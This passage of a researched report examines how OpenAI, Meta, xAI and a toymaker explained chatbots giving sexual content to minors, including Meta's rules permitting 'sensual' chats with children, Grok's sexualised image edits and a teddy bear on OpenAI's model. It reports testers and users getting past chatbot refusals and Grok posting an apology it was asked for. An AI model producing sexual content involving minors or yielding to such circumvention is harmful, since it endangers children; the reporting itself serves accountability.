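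OpenAI may not have used the word for that reason, but a company has the same incentive to say "bug" whether or not there was one, so the word alone is poor evidence of one. A company with a real bug can usually add details that other companies would have to invent, such as the name of the software library and the hour the problem began.

Coombs's *Crisis Management and Communications* reviews studies in which the same crisis did less damage to an organisation's reputation when the organisation reported it first. In one study, organisations that did so fared equally well whichever type of response they gave. OpenAI missed that opportunity with minors' accounts, because the public heard about the failure from TechCrunch. These studies measure reputation, however, and a company can report a failure first and still give the wrong cause.

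### What outsiders would need to check the claim

OpenAI's accounts of the 2023 leak and the flattery contain many of the details that outsiders would need, so it would not be unrealistic to expect the same for a failure that affects minors. A company that blames a bug for sexual replies to minors should publish:

- the component that failed, and whether the fault lay in code, a setting, training or a written rule
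- when the failure began and ended, and what the company had changed shortly before
- how often the chatbot complied with the same requests on minors' and adults' accounts
- how many minors' accounts received such replies, and how the company counted them
- which tests it ran before release, whether they covered minors' accounts, and what doubts staff raised
- how often the chatbot complied before and after the fix, with the number of attempts
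- how the company would notice if the failure came back

For the 2023 leak, OpenAI reported the time of the change that triggered it, the share of subscribers whose payment details may have been exposed, and what was wrong with the code. In the flattery review, it described its tests and admitted that it had gone ahead despite some testers' doubts.

A company worried that publishing the test requests would help people get round its filters could publish only the counts and give the requests to an outside tester in confidence. Nothing on the list requires it to release a teenager's conversation.

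The comparison between minors' and adults' accounts would show whether to look for the cause in how ChatGPT handled minors. If adults' accounts received explicit replies as often, the timing of any increase could help identify the cause. A sudden rise after the model update of 27 March or 25 April would suggest a training failure, while a rise soon after 12 February would point to OpenAI's decision to relax its rules. If the rate was just as high in January, the failure predated all of these changes, and OpenAI would have to explain why a news site found it before the company did.

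## Meta's two explanations: an unrealistic test and a mistaken rule

Meta has twice had to explain its chatbots' romantic or sexual conversations with minors, and it did not blame a bug either time. In April 2025 it dismissed a newspaper's tests as unrealistic. In August 2025, when Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules let chatbots be romantic with children, the company said those rules were a mistake. Both explanations concern the same chatbots in the same year, so each helps in assessing the other.

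### The Wall Street Journal's tests

In early 2025 Meta offered two kinds of chatbot on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta AI, the official assistant, appeared in the apps' search bars. Users had also made a vast range of chatbot characters, many with a tool called AI Studio. Meta approved these characters and recommended some as popular.

For *Meta's 'Digital Companions' Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025), Wall Street Journal reporters held hundreds of conversations with both kinds of chatbot over several months. They began in January, after learning that Meta staff were worried, and published in late April. When they posed as minors, they gave ages from 13 to 17, according to EMARKETER's *Meta's AI companions will cross the line with teens, researchers find*. Some of the Instagram accounts were registered with an age of 13, and in some conversations the tester began by stating an age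 and school grade.

Meta AI took part in sexual roleplay with the 13-year-olds' accounts anyway. It routinely made the user's youth part of the scene, and in one conversation about a 17-year-old it described the relationship as a crime. The age was in the conversation and the model used it, so Meta AI cannot simply have mistaken a child for an adult. In the ChatGPT case, nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the users' ages reached the model.

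Meta AI often refused or tried to steer the user towards something innocent, but the testers could regularly bring the scene back with a simple request.

Most of the popular user-made characters would take part in sexual scenes with adults, and some steered the conversation that way. Several played minors, including one that gave its age as 12, so even their scenes with adults were sexualised depictions of minors. The newspaper gave Meta transcripts from one of these characters in February 2025, and it was still available two months later.

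The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta AI "often" refused and that testers "regularly" overcame the refusals, but it didn't say what share of the test conversations turned sexual. The tests are good evidence that a 13-year-old's account could get this content, but they give little indication of how many 13-year-olds did.

Meta's safety staff had reached similar conclusions. One employee wrote in an internal note that Meta AI would break its rules "within a few prompts", even for a user who had said they were 13. The examples came from red-teaming, in which testers attack a product to find its weaknesses.

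People familiar with Meta's decisions told the newspaper that the company had loosened the chatbots' limits deliberately. At a 2023 contest at Defcon, a hacker conference, Meta's chatbot proved much harder to push into misbehaving than its rivals, but also more boring. Afterwards, product managers told staff that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was upset that the team was being too cautious. Meta then exempted romantic roleplay from its ban on explicit content, despite warnings from staff that this would give minors access to chatbots that engage in sexual fantasy, and adults access to sexualised characters who were minors.

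In late 2024, safety staff pressed for tighter limits on what minors could access. Employees said Zuckerberg first vetoed a proposal to restrict companion characters to older teenagers. He later agreed to bar accounts registered to teenagers from user-made characters. A Meta spokesman denied that Zuckerberg had resisted safeguards.

If this account is right, the exemption was a policy choice, and staff had predicted sexual roleplay with 13-year-olds, even if nobody at Meta wanted it. The account relies heavily on unnamed people, although internal documents that New Mexico later filed in court support part of it.

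### Meta's reply and the 0.02% figure

Meta called the tests manipulative and unrepresentative of how most people use AI companions. A spokesman said the use described was "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". He said the company had nevertheless made changes to hinder anyone else who wanted to "spend hours manipulating our products". Google responded similarly about Gemini, and OpenAI later objected to tests of its teenage mode.

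Meta was probably right that the tests were not typical of ordinary use, and Google was probably right to say the same about Gemini. The changes aren't an admission that the problem was common, since a careful company would fix a rare problem too.

The claim about hours of manipulation is much weaker. A Meta employee had written that a few prompts were enough, and some user-made characters brought up sexual topics without any manipulation. People who worked on Meta's AI characters also said that the main use was companionship, often with romantic overtones, so seeking romance from these products was not unusual.

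Meta also said that sexual content made up 0.02% of the replies that Meta AI and AI Studio gave to users under 18 over 30 days, according to Dataconomy's *Meta AI caught in unsafe conversations with underage users* (2025).

The number weakens the case for the word "hypothetical", because it means some real minors were receiving sexual replies. How bad that was depends on what Meta counted as "sexual content". If it included factual answers about puberty or contraception, some of those replies were harmless or even useful.

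A rate of 0.02% is one sexual reply in 5,000. If those replies were spread evenly, a teenager who gets 50 replies a day, or 18,250 a year, would get about 3.7 sexual replies a year, which makes the problem sound small.

But sexual replies are unlikely to be spread evenly. A teenager who uses a chatbot only for chemistry homework will probably never see one, while a single roleplay can contain dozens. Take 10,000 teenagers who each get 50 replies a day for 30 days. Together they receive 15 million replies, and 0.02% of those is 3,000. The same 3,000 could fall in very different ways:

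| How the 3,000 sexual replies fall | Teenagers who receive any | Sexual replies each in the month |
|---|---|---|
| As evenly as possible | 3,000 | 1 |
| In short exchanges | 300 | 10 |
| In long roleplays | 30 | 100 |

Meta's average is the same whether a chatbot occasionally says something unsuitable to many teenagers (the first row) or has an extended sexual relationship with a few of them (the last row). The second case is the greater worry for a parent or a psychologist.

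The average also includes every reply about homework, football and recipes, which keeps the rate low even if the safeguards work badly. Suppose that one reply in 1,000 comes from a conversation in which a minor is trying to start a romantic scene, and that all the sexual replies come from those conversations. An overall rate of 0.02% would then mean that 20% of the replies in those conversations were sexual (0.02% ÷ 0.1%). Meta's figure is therefore compatible with safeguards that fail very often when a teenager tries to start such a scene.

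Meta's figure doesn't contradict the newspaper's findings, because Meta measured how often minors received sexual replies, while the newspaper tested whether a minor who wanted them could get them. If a minor can, Meta has to fix the safeguards, even if few minors try.

Even a tiny rate can produce many sexual replies. In a letter to Meta published by the South Carolina Attorney General's Office (2025), state attorneys general noted that nearly a billion people used the company's assistant every month. The number of minors among them isn't public, but Instagram figures from one state give some idea of the scale. In March 2024 Instagram had 195,453 monthly users aged 13 to 17 in New Mexico, according to New Mexico's First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). If each had received 50 chatbot replies a month, a rate of 0.02%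 would have meant nearly 2,000 sexual replies a month.

The 0.02% figure also depends on how well Meta's method recognised sexual content. The count may have missed roleplay without explicit words, and it presumably left out minors who had registered as adults. The choice of month matters too, because Meta was tightening access for teenagers around that time.

The New Mexico court found a similar weakness in Meta's regular public reports on how common harmful content is on its platforms. An expert witness, Nathaniel Lubin, testified that these reports measure what Meta detects, not how much harm there is. The judge found that the reports did not adequately inform the public about the risks to young users. They cover social media posts rather than chatbots, but a rate based on detected content has the same limitation for both.

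Meta has measured risk more usefully before. In June 2019 it studied which Instagram accounts its software recommended to "groomers", adults who approach children for sexual purposes. Teenagers made up 26% of those recommendations, according to an internal document in the New Mexico case. The study was informative because it looked at the people most likely to cause harm. Recommendations of teenagers to groomers would presumably have looked rare if Meta had averaged over all Instagram users. For chatbots, the equivalent would be to measure the share of minors' attempts at romantic roleplay that succeed, and the number of minors who have had at least one such conversation.

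### The Content Risk Standards

Four months after the newspaper's report, Reuters revealed an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Global News carried the Reuters report under the title *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows*. The document ran to more than 200 pages and told staff and contractors which replies to treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's chatbots. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it.

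The standards allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child and to comment on a child's attractiveness. One example of an acceptable reply was addressed to an eight-year-old. The standards did not allow chatbots to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. According to the document, acceptable replies were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable".

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the passages about children "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said that Meta had removed them. He said those policies prohibited content that sexualises children and sexualised roleplay between adults and minors. He also said that such conversations should never have been allowed and that Meta had not enforced its ban on them consistently. Meta declined to give Reuters the revised document.

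Meta was in effect admitting to an error in its rules. This explanation is in one respect the clearest so far, because Reuters could quote the passages that Meta called erroneous, while OpenAI never identified its bug. A chatbot that flirted with a child under these rules was working as instructed, so engineers would not have found a defect in it.

### Can an approved rule be a slip?

Stone's description of the passages as "erroneous" fits three explanations. Someone may have typed "acceptable" where they meant "unacceptable". The writer may have intended the passages, and the people who approved the document failed to notice them. Or everyone may have understood the passages and approved them, and Meta later regretted it. Only the third would be a decision by the company as a whole.

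The document's length is one reason to think the passages were approved by oversight. Few senior people read 200 pages of examples closely, and a lawyer may check the parts on legal advice and skip the rest. Large organisations often approve documents that contain mistakes. The passages were also an obvious danger to Meta's reputation, so it is hard to believe that a chief ethicist would have read them carefully and approved them.

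A typing error is very unlikely, though, because the passages included a general permission, examples of acceptable replies and a limit for children under 13, which somebody had to choose. Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, called the supposed error "inexplicable" in a letter published by his office. He also pointed out that Meta claims to bar children from its platforms, yet the document repeatedly used them in its examples. Common Dreams quoted an advocate who argued that a policy explicitly allowing such conversations is "not an oversight".

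The timing also counts against Meta. The newspaper had reported sexual roleplay with 13-year-olds' accounts in April, which gave Meta good reason to reread its rules on romance and children. Meta removed the passages only in August, after Reuters had asked about them, so for four months it either didn't check the rules or checked them and left the passages in.

Meta's repair in April is perhaps the best evidence that its policy allowed romance with minors. When the newspaper presented its findings, Meta created a separate version of Meta AI for accounts registered to teenagers, which refused to go beyond kissing. If Meta's policy had ruled out romance with minors, this version would presumably have stopped the scene before the kiss. Its limit was much closer to the internal standards, which allowed romance. Engineers in a hurry may have settled for whatever limit they could add quickly, but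 that doesn't explain why the standards allowed romance too.

The passages seem to reflect a judgement that Meta later disowned, though some of the people who approved the document may never have read them. The drafting history would settle the question by showing who wrote the passages, when, and whether any reviewer objected.

### Which text was the real policy?

Stone's defence assumes that Meta had a real policy against such conversations and that the standards contradicted it. This is possible, since a company can have a code of conduct and a training manual that contradicts it, and most people would say that the code prevails.

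But the standards guided the chatbots' training. If a contractor followed them and marked a romantic reply to a child as acceptable, training could make such replies more likely, regardless of Meta's other policies. The standards were therefore the policy that mattered for how the chatbots behaved, while the other policies mattered for what Meta was prepared to defend in public.

Parents had no way of knowing this. In its guide for parents, Meta told them that its AI tools had guidelines on what a model "can and cannot produce", but it did not mention companionship or romantic roleplay. A parent would naturally have assumed that the guidelines ruled out romance with children.

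The two texts may also have conflicted less than Stone suggested. The policies, as Stone described them, banned content that *sexualises* children and *sexualised* roleplay between adults and minors, while the standards permitted *romantic or sensual* conversation. Someone trying to reconcile them could have decided that a love scene without sex was romantic but not sexualised. A vague public rule allows that distinction, though most parents would reject it and Meta now does too.

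The standards probably also explain part of what the testers found in the spring. Meta didn't remove the passages until August, so they were very likely in force during the tests. If so, Meta's graders had instructions to accept the kind of romantic reply that a tester received on a 13-year-old's account. Meta called that use "hypothetical", but the standards included examples of it.

However, the passages that Reuters reported did not permit the graphic scenes, which also required a failure of training or of a filter. The rule made that failure more likely by allowing the model to flirt with a child, because the model then had to find the right place to stop in a conversation that became a little more intimate with each message. If it had been required to refuse romance with any minor, it could have stopped at the first request.

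### What Meta changed for teenagers

Meta first responded to the newspaper's reporting by blocking accounts registered to minors from sexual roleplay with Meta AI. It also sharply limited explicit conversations in the voices of celebrities. Meta had promised the celebrities that nobody would use their voices that way. But in the last days before publication, testers found that Meta AI still often allowed sexual scenes with a user who said they were underage. The new restriction depended on the account's recorded age, not on what the user said.

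In a May 2025 letter, the attorneys general asked Meta whether it had deliberately removed safeguards to allow sexual or romantic roleplay. That was a better question than whether the tests were realistic, because Meta's records would show whether it had made that decision.

After the standards became public, Meta promised to go further and update its chatbots. According to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*, they would avoid conversations with minors that simulate sexual attraction, and would refer young users to experts instead of discussing self-harm with them directly. Because the promise covers attraction as well as sex, it would rule out the romantic conversations that the standards had allowed. The update was necessary because deleting a passage from the standards doesn't by itself change a model that has already learned from it.

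In 2026 Meta mostly added tools for parents. In April it began to give them some information about what their teenagers asked AI in its apps. In July it announced that it would alert a linked parent about chats that suggest a risk of suicide, according to ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents* (2026). On 5 October it extended supervision to the separate Meta AI app. Parents who turn it on can see the topics their teenager has asked about in the past seven days, but not the conversations, according to Hutchinson's *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (2026). They can also replace the default "13+" setting with a stricter one called Limited Content.

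Showing parents topics instead of transcripts is a reasonable compromise, since a 16-year-old asking about sexuality or a violent parent may need privacy. But parents will learn about a sexual roleplay only if Meta's software recognises it and gives it an alarming label. "Relationships" or "creative writing" would be accurate but wouldn't worry them. Supervision also doesn't protect teenagers whose parents never turn it on, so the default setting matters more than any of these tools.

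### The New Mexico case

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023, before most of these events, over harm to children from Facebook and Instagram. Its attorney general, Raúl Torrez, later used the case to make internal documents about chatbots public. According to *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors*, a news report carried by LexisNexis in January 2026, a court filing included employees' emails and messages. These indicated that Zuckerberg had approved minors' access to companion chatbots after safety staff warned that the bots could have sexual interactions.

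The filing supports the newspaper's 2025 account with documents as well as unnamed sources. It came from one side in a lawsuit, which had an incentive to choose the most damaging messages. But staff warnings before a decision are evidence of a policy choice rather than an accident, and neither of Meta's explanations accounts for them.

The case went to trial in two parts. In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had broken New Mexico's consumer protection law 75,000 times. It imposed $375 million in penalties, the maximum of $5,000 for each violation. The jurors had to decide how many people under 18 in the state had used the platforms without being properly informed of the risks, or would have stayed away if they had been, but they did not have to decide whether Meta's chatbot rules were a mistake.

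On 6 August 2026 Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, meaning that they unreasonably interfered with a right of the general public. Biedscheid compared the platforms to a factory, and the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children to its pollution. Meta was to pay another $567 million, bringing the total to $942 million.

The ruling's findings of fact cover chatbots in only one short paragraph, which cites Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation. Levine testified that adults and adolescents can misuse Meta's chatbots to create sexualised interactions, and that these interactions are dangerous for minors. The findings give no failure rate for the chatbots, and the internal test results they describe concern Instagram's recommendations. Although the case added a good deal of evidence about Meta's decisions, it added very little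 about how often its chatbots failed.

The judge's order on chatbots goes further than the findings might suggest. Gioino (2026), in *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*, quoted Torrez as saying New Mexico had won "a direct ban on romantic and sexualized AI chatbot interactions with minors". The ban covers romance as well as sex, so the conversations that Meta's standards once marked as acceptable would now violate a court order.

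For now, the measures apply only to children in New Mexico, and Meta has no deadline to introduce them, according to Huamani and Schuettler (2026), in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*. Many of them also depend on Meta knowing which users are minors. The New Mexico Department of Justice said the reforms would last five years under the court's supervision. Meta said it would appeal, and Source NM reported that Torrez expected the appeal to take "months, if not years". A separate New Mexico verdict in October 2026, covered in PBS News' *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever* (2026), was about privacy on Facebook and does not affect this case.

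Meta's national settlement gives teenagers elsewhere in the United States no equivalent protection. In late August 2026 Meta agreed with 51 other attorneys general to pay up to $18 billion over ten years and to change how Facebook and Instagram work for minors, subject to court approval. The terms include a default limit of two hours a day, a block on use at night, stronger age checks and an independent auditor for five years. Torrez told Gioino that they do not include a ban on romantic or sexualised chatbot conversations. By then Torrez was drafting a state law to extend child-safety protections to AI chatbots.

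## Lapsed safeguards at xAI, and developers who break a model maker's rules

At the end of 2025, Grok posted sexualised images of children on X, Elon Musk's social network, and posts from Grok's account attributed them to "lapses in safeguards". Some weeks earlier, testers had found that a talking teddy bear running on an OpenAI model would discuss sex with them, and OpenAI blamed the toymaker for breaking its rules.

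### What Grok posted

Anyone on X can tag Grok in a reply and get a public answer. In late December X added an "edit image" button, according to TRT World (2026). Users could have Grok alter a photo someone else had posted to remove the person's clothes or put them in a bikini, and some did this to photos of children. Bloomberg's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026) reported that Grok created and published images of minors in minimal clothing, although xAI's policy prohibits sexualising children. Some of the images later disappeared from X.

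The settings that OpenAI, Google and Meta apply to minors' accounts would not have protected the child in the photo, who might never have used a chatbot. The images were also public, whereas usually only the user sees a sexual roleplay with a chatbot.

### Apologies that a chatbot wrote

On 1 January 2026 Grok's account replied to a user that there were "isolated cases" of people requesting and receiving such images, and that xAI had safeguards but was still improving them. The next day it posted that "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them". In another post it expressed deep regret for an image Grok had shared on 28 December of two girls estimated to be 12 to 16. CBS News' *Grok chatbot allowed users to create digitally altered photos of minors* quoted all three posts. When CBS News asked xAI for comment, the company replied "Legacy Media Lies".

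Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) noted that Grok wrote the apology because a user asked for one. It found no official acknowledgement in the feeds of Grok, xAI, X's safety team or Musk.

A company's account of a failure is useful if someone has investigated the failure and the company must stand by the findings. Nothing suggests that either was true of the apology. A model asked for an apology produces the usual elements, such as regret, a mention of the law and a promise to do better. A user who had asked for a defiant refusal to apologise could probably have got one. According to the post, xAI was reviewing the matter, but there is no sign that the model had any information about what xAI's staff were doing. The date in the post also needs checking, because Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* puts the launch of the editing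 feature a day later, on 29 December, though users may have had another way to request edits before then.

The posts about lapses are harder to judge because nothing public shows where their wording came from. xAI controls Grok's instructions, so an employee may have supplied it, or the model may have put it together from what users were writing.

Many news reports treated the posts as admissions anyway. CBS News wrote that Grok had "independently taken some responsibility". By February, Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026) attributed the words "isolated" and "lapses in safeguards" to xAI. As far as anyone can tell, the company itself had neither apologized nor given an explanation. xAI is responsible for both the posts and the images because its product published them, but the posts are not evidence of what went wrong.

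### How isolated the cases were

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, later examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok generated between 29 December and 9 January. It estimated that 3 million of the 4.6 million were sexualised, including about 23,000 that showed children, or one every 41 seconds, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. A more conservative review by The New York Times (2026) estimated that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women.

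CCDH's estimate for children would rest on only about 100 images in the sample. Sampling error alone means the true number could be between roughly 18,500 and 27,500, and nobody can reliably tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old in a picture. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, wrote of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. That goes too far, because the estimate could be too high as well as too low, and a sexualised image does not always meet the legal definition. But even 18,500 images would be far too many to call "isolated cases".

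"Isolated" might refer to a small share instead of a small number. Sexualised images of children made up about 0.5% of the images Grok generated. That is 25 times the 0.02% that Meta reported for its chatbots, although Meta counted every reply and CCDH counted only images. Even a small share doesn't protect a child whose picture anyone can save and repost. Stefan Turkheimer of RAINN, an American group that works against sexual violence, told CBS News that "nothing on the internet is isolated".

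### Whether a safeguard had lapsed

There is a good deal of evidence that xAI's safeguards were weak to begin with, so calling them "lapsed" may be misleading, because it implies they once worked.

Virginia sued Musk's companies in November 2026, and its complaint cites system prompts that xAI had published. The prompts told Grok to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean that someone is underage, according to *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026). There is an innocent reason for such a rule, since people often call adult women girls and a 19-year-old is a teenager, but it resolves doubt in favour of the person making the request. OpenAI has promised that ChatGPT will do the reverse and use its under-18 version when it is unsure of a user's age. If Virginia has described the prompts fairly, part of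 the cause was an error in Grok's rules, and repairing a filter would not have been enough.

People who worked at xAI also say the company had little safety work left. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test*, Vergnolle cites internal documents that put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025. By the end of that year, Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users. A former employee quoted in *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* linked Grok's turn towards sexual content partly to xAI's decision to let its safety team go. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* reports that another said Musk saw safety measures as censorship and pushed for a less restricted model. In a lawsuit, former xAI engineer Devin Kim claims that he repeatedly complained about Grok's safety. He says xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present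 his concerns to its leaders, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026).

These accounts call for some caution. Two of the former employees are anonymous, Kim is suing the company, and Musk described some of the departures as a restructuring to work faster. The states' lawsuits add less new evidence than they seem to, because Virginia and Oregon drew heavily on published journalism. New Mexico, which sued on 1 December 2026, alleges that employees, testers and users had repeatedly warned the companies about this kind of image. Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026) notes that the state's announcement doesn't say when they gave those warnings.

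xAI's public decisions need no inside source. The company marketed Grok as willing to answer "spicy" questions that other chatbots reject, and in 2025 it gave its image and video generator a "Spicy Mode". That August, a writer for The Verge tested the generator, and it produced nude images of Taylor Swift without a request for nudity. xAI therefore had a public warning about real people's likenesses four months before X added the editing button. X's annual risk reports to the European Union never mentioned Grok, according to Vergnolle, and one of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk.

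A company that lets users digitally undress adults should expect its tool to produce such images of children too, because the tool has to judge from a photo or the user's description whether each person is an adult. A tool that refuses to undress anyone avoids that judgement. CCDH estimated that Grok was producing more than 11,000 sexualised images an hour, so mistakes were certain. Allowing such edits of adults was therefore a policy choice that made sexualised images of children very likely, and the word "lapse" describes at most the failure of the last filter that should have caught them.

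The company has since moved towards a different explanation, which is that users misuse Grok. In July 2026 it sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, while other plaintiffs were arguing in court that the company was to blame (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*). By November xAI had become SpaceX Super Intelligence, and it told the Associated Press that it had tightened its protections promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool.

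Users who asked for these images bear responsibility, and making such material is a serious crime. But "found ways" suggests some ingenuity, and the user in New Mexico's complaint, as described in MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026), only replies to a photo with a one-line request. Virginia does allege that some users shared tricks for getting around Grok's limits, and that the companies were slow to respond even then.

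### What changed and what retests found

X limited the image tool to paying users on 9 January. Virginia's lawyers wrote that this "simply made that generation profitable". On 14 January the company announced "technological measures" to stop "the Grok account" from editing photos to show real people in revealing clothes. The measures applied to all X users, including paying subscribers, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026).

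The words "the Grok account" do not cover Grok's separate app and website. Engadget reported that the app could still undress real people after the change. xAI seems to have restricted one route to the model and left the model itself largely unchanged.

Nine reporters then tested the chatbot for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), telling it that the people in the photos had not consented. It complied with 45 of 55 requests, and later with 29 of 43, according to Particle.news' *New Tests Find Musk’s Grok Still Generates Non‑Consensual Sexualized Images*. The rate fell from 82% to 67%, but with so few requests the drop could be due to chance. Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused comparable requests, so a much stronger safeguard was clearly possible. Reuters did find that Grok's public account on X was no longer producing sexualized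 images in such large numbers.

The Reuters test used photos of adults, so its results don't show how often Grok would still have complied if the photos had shown children. Reporters can't repeat the test with a photo of a child, because American law bars anyone from producing child sexual abuse material. A company could fill part of this gap by publishing how many requests for such material its filters block and how many images it later removes.

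In a letter announced by the D.C. Attorney General's office in *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*, attorneys general from across the United States asked xAI to block new images and to explain how it would remove existing ones and let users decide whether Grok could edit their content. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit fakes of celebrities were still on Grok's platform.

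### A teddy bear on OpenAI's model

Kumma is a $99 teddy bear from FoloToy, a Singapore-based company. It sends what a child says to a language model over the internet, then speaks the model's reply aloud.

In *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) tested Kumma and three other talking toys for the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group. Kumma discussed adult sexual topics at length and brought up ones the testers hadn't mentioned. Some of the toys also gave advice on where to find knives or matches. Companies sell such toys for children aged 3 to 12.

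The testers raised the subject of sex themselves, and some of their conversations lasted up to an hour. According to CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* (2025), they conceded that a child was unlikely to use the adult term they had started with or to ask the follow-up questions an adult would. But it is still worrying that the bear introduced new topics, because a child who stumbled on the subject could have heard far more than they had asked about.

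The bear ran on one of OpenAI's models, but OpenAI blamed the toymaker for the failure. After a similar failure seven months earlier, in April 2025, when ChatGPT wrote sexual content for test accounts, OpenAI said the cause was a bug in its own product.

OpenAI told Fox Business, "We suspended this developer for violating our policies" (*Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*). It said its rules against endangering or sexualising minors applied to every developer, and that it monitored and enforced them. FoloToy temporarily stopped selling all its AI toys.

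Kumma was soon back on sale. According to the news agency AFP, FoloToy's website said that it now used Coze, a platform from the Chinese company ByteDance. PIRG found that the bear had improved. But Landymore reported in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that FoloToy was still claiming in March 2026 to offer OpenAI's GPT-5.1, while OpenAI told PIRG that the toymaker's access remained revoked. FoloToy may have been making a false claim, or it may have opened a new account under another name; OpenAI did not clarify which.

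### Who could have prevented it

OpenAI's settings for teenagers apply to ChatGPT accounts, which toys don't use. A toymaker buys access through an API, which lets its software send text to OpenAI's model, and writes its own system prompt. The protections for minors built into ChatGPT don't come with the model, so the toymaker has to supply its own.

| Party | What it decided | What it could have checked |
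|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | How the model behaves without a developer's instructions, and who can buy access | Whether a developer's product was for children |
| FoloToy | Which model Kumma used, and with what instructions and filters | How the finished bear behaved in long conversations |
| Online shops | Which toys to list, and for what ages | Whether anyone had tested the toy independently |

FoloToy chose the default setting, which matters a great deal in a toy because a four-year-old will not look for a safer one. The company could also have run PIRG's test before selling any bears, since the test required only the toy and some patience. Most of the blame for Kumma therefore belongs to FoloToy, and OpenAI was right that the company had broken its rules.

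But OpenAI had decided to sell access for children's products, even though it tells the public that ChatGPT is not meant for children under 13. Senators raised this contradiction with the Federal Trade Commission in a letter from the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026). OpenAI still let several toymakers use its models in 2026, and said the toymakers were responsible for keeping minors safe.

OpenAI's filters on developers' traffic also have a weakness. A conversation about sex may be acceptable in an app for adults but never in a teddy bear, and a filter can't distinguish the two from the words alone. OpenAI would have to know what the developer was building, and it did not ask. When PIRG's staff signed up as developers in March 2026, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked what they planned to build and whether it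 was for minors. PIRG then built a simulated teddy bear on three of the platforms, in under 15 minutes each.

A question on a form would let the model maker apply stricter filters to honest developers and give it a list of products to test, but it would not stop a dishonest developer. A rule alone is not enough either. Google forbids developers to use its models in products for minors, but PIRG found at least five toys whose sellers claimed to use Gemini.

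The split is more complicated for role-playing characters, which users create on websites that run on other companies' models. In March 2025 the research company Graphika reported at least 10,000 characters designed to promote harm, including eating disorders, self-harm and the sexualisation of minors. They ran on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and appeared on sites such as Character.AI and Chub AI, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 975*. The total covers all these harms, so it doesn't show how many characters sexualised minors. The people who write these characters often want the forbidden output, and some deliberately disabled the model's refusals. "A user broke the rules" is therefore a better explanation for these characters than for Kumma, whose maker had no evident reason to want such conversations. But the site decides whether to publish a character, and the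 model maker can cut off a site that keeps publishing harmful ones.

### What suspending a developer achieves

Kumma's later record is the best argument for suspension. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that in PIRG's next annual test, in November 2026, the bear cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. The suspension, the bad publicity and the halt in sales came at once, so it is impossible to say which persuaded FoloToy to improve the bear. But the improvement has lasted a year, which suggests that a toymaker can build a bear that reliably changes the subject.

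Other toymakers had not done so. PIRG tested seven toys that November, and two of them, the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, gave sexually explicit answers. Their filters became less reliable as the conversations went on. Alilo's bunny had also failed the year before, and the company had promised a "rigorous and detailed" review.

Suspending FoloToy did nothing about those toys, because it removed one customer and left the model, the sign-up process and every other customer as they were. R.J. Cross of PIRG told CNN in 2025 that taking one product off the market was "a good step but far from a systemic fix". To deal with the cause, a model maker would test children's products before they went on sale, or refuse to supply them until it had a model fit for children.

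Shops may end up doing some of this instead. On 23 November 2026, more than 155 child safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling chatbot toys for under-16s until independent tests showed they were safe. They had found more than 50 such toys on Amazon's American site, including many that sellers promoted for children as young as three but listed as being for ages 16 to 18. *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store* (Ulanoff, 2026) reported that ten days later Amazon was removing many of the toys and introducing safety checks for new ones.

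## What it means for a company to know that a user is a minor

A company that sells a talking teddy bear can assume its users are children. ChatGPT serves 13-year-olds and pensioners through the same website, so OpenAI has to work out which users are minors before it can treat them differently. *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that all chatbot makers need some kind of age assurance, a term that covers both checking and estimating a user's age.

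### Declared, predicted and verified age

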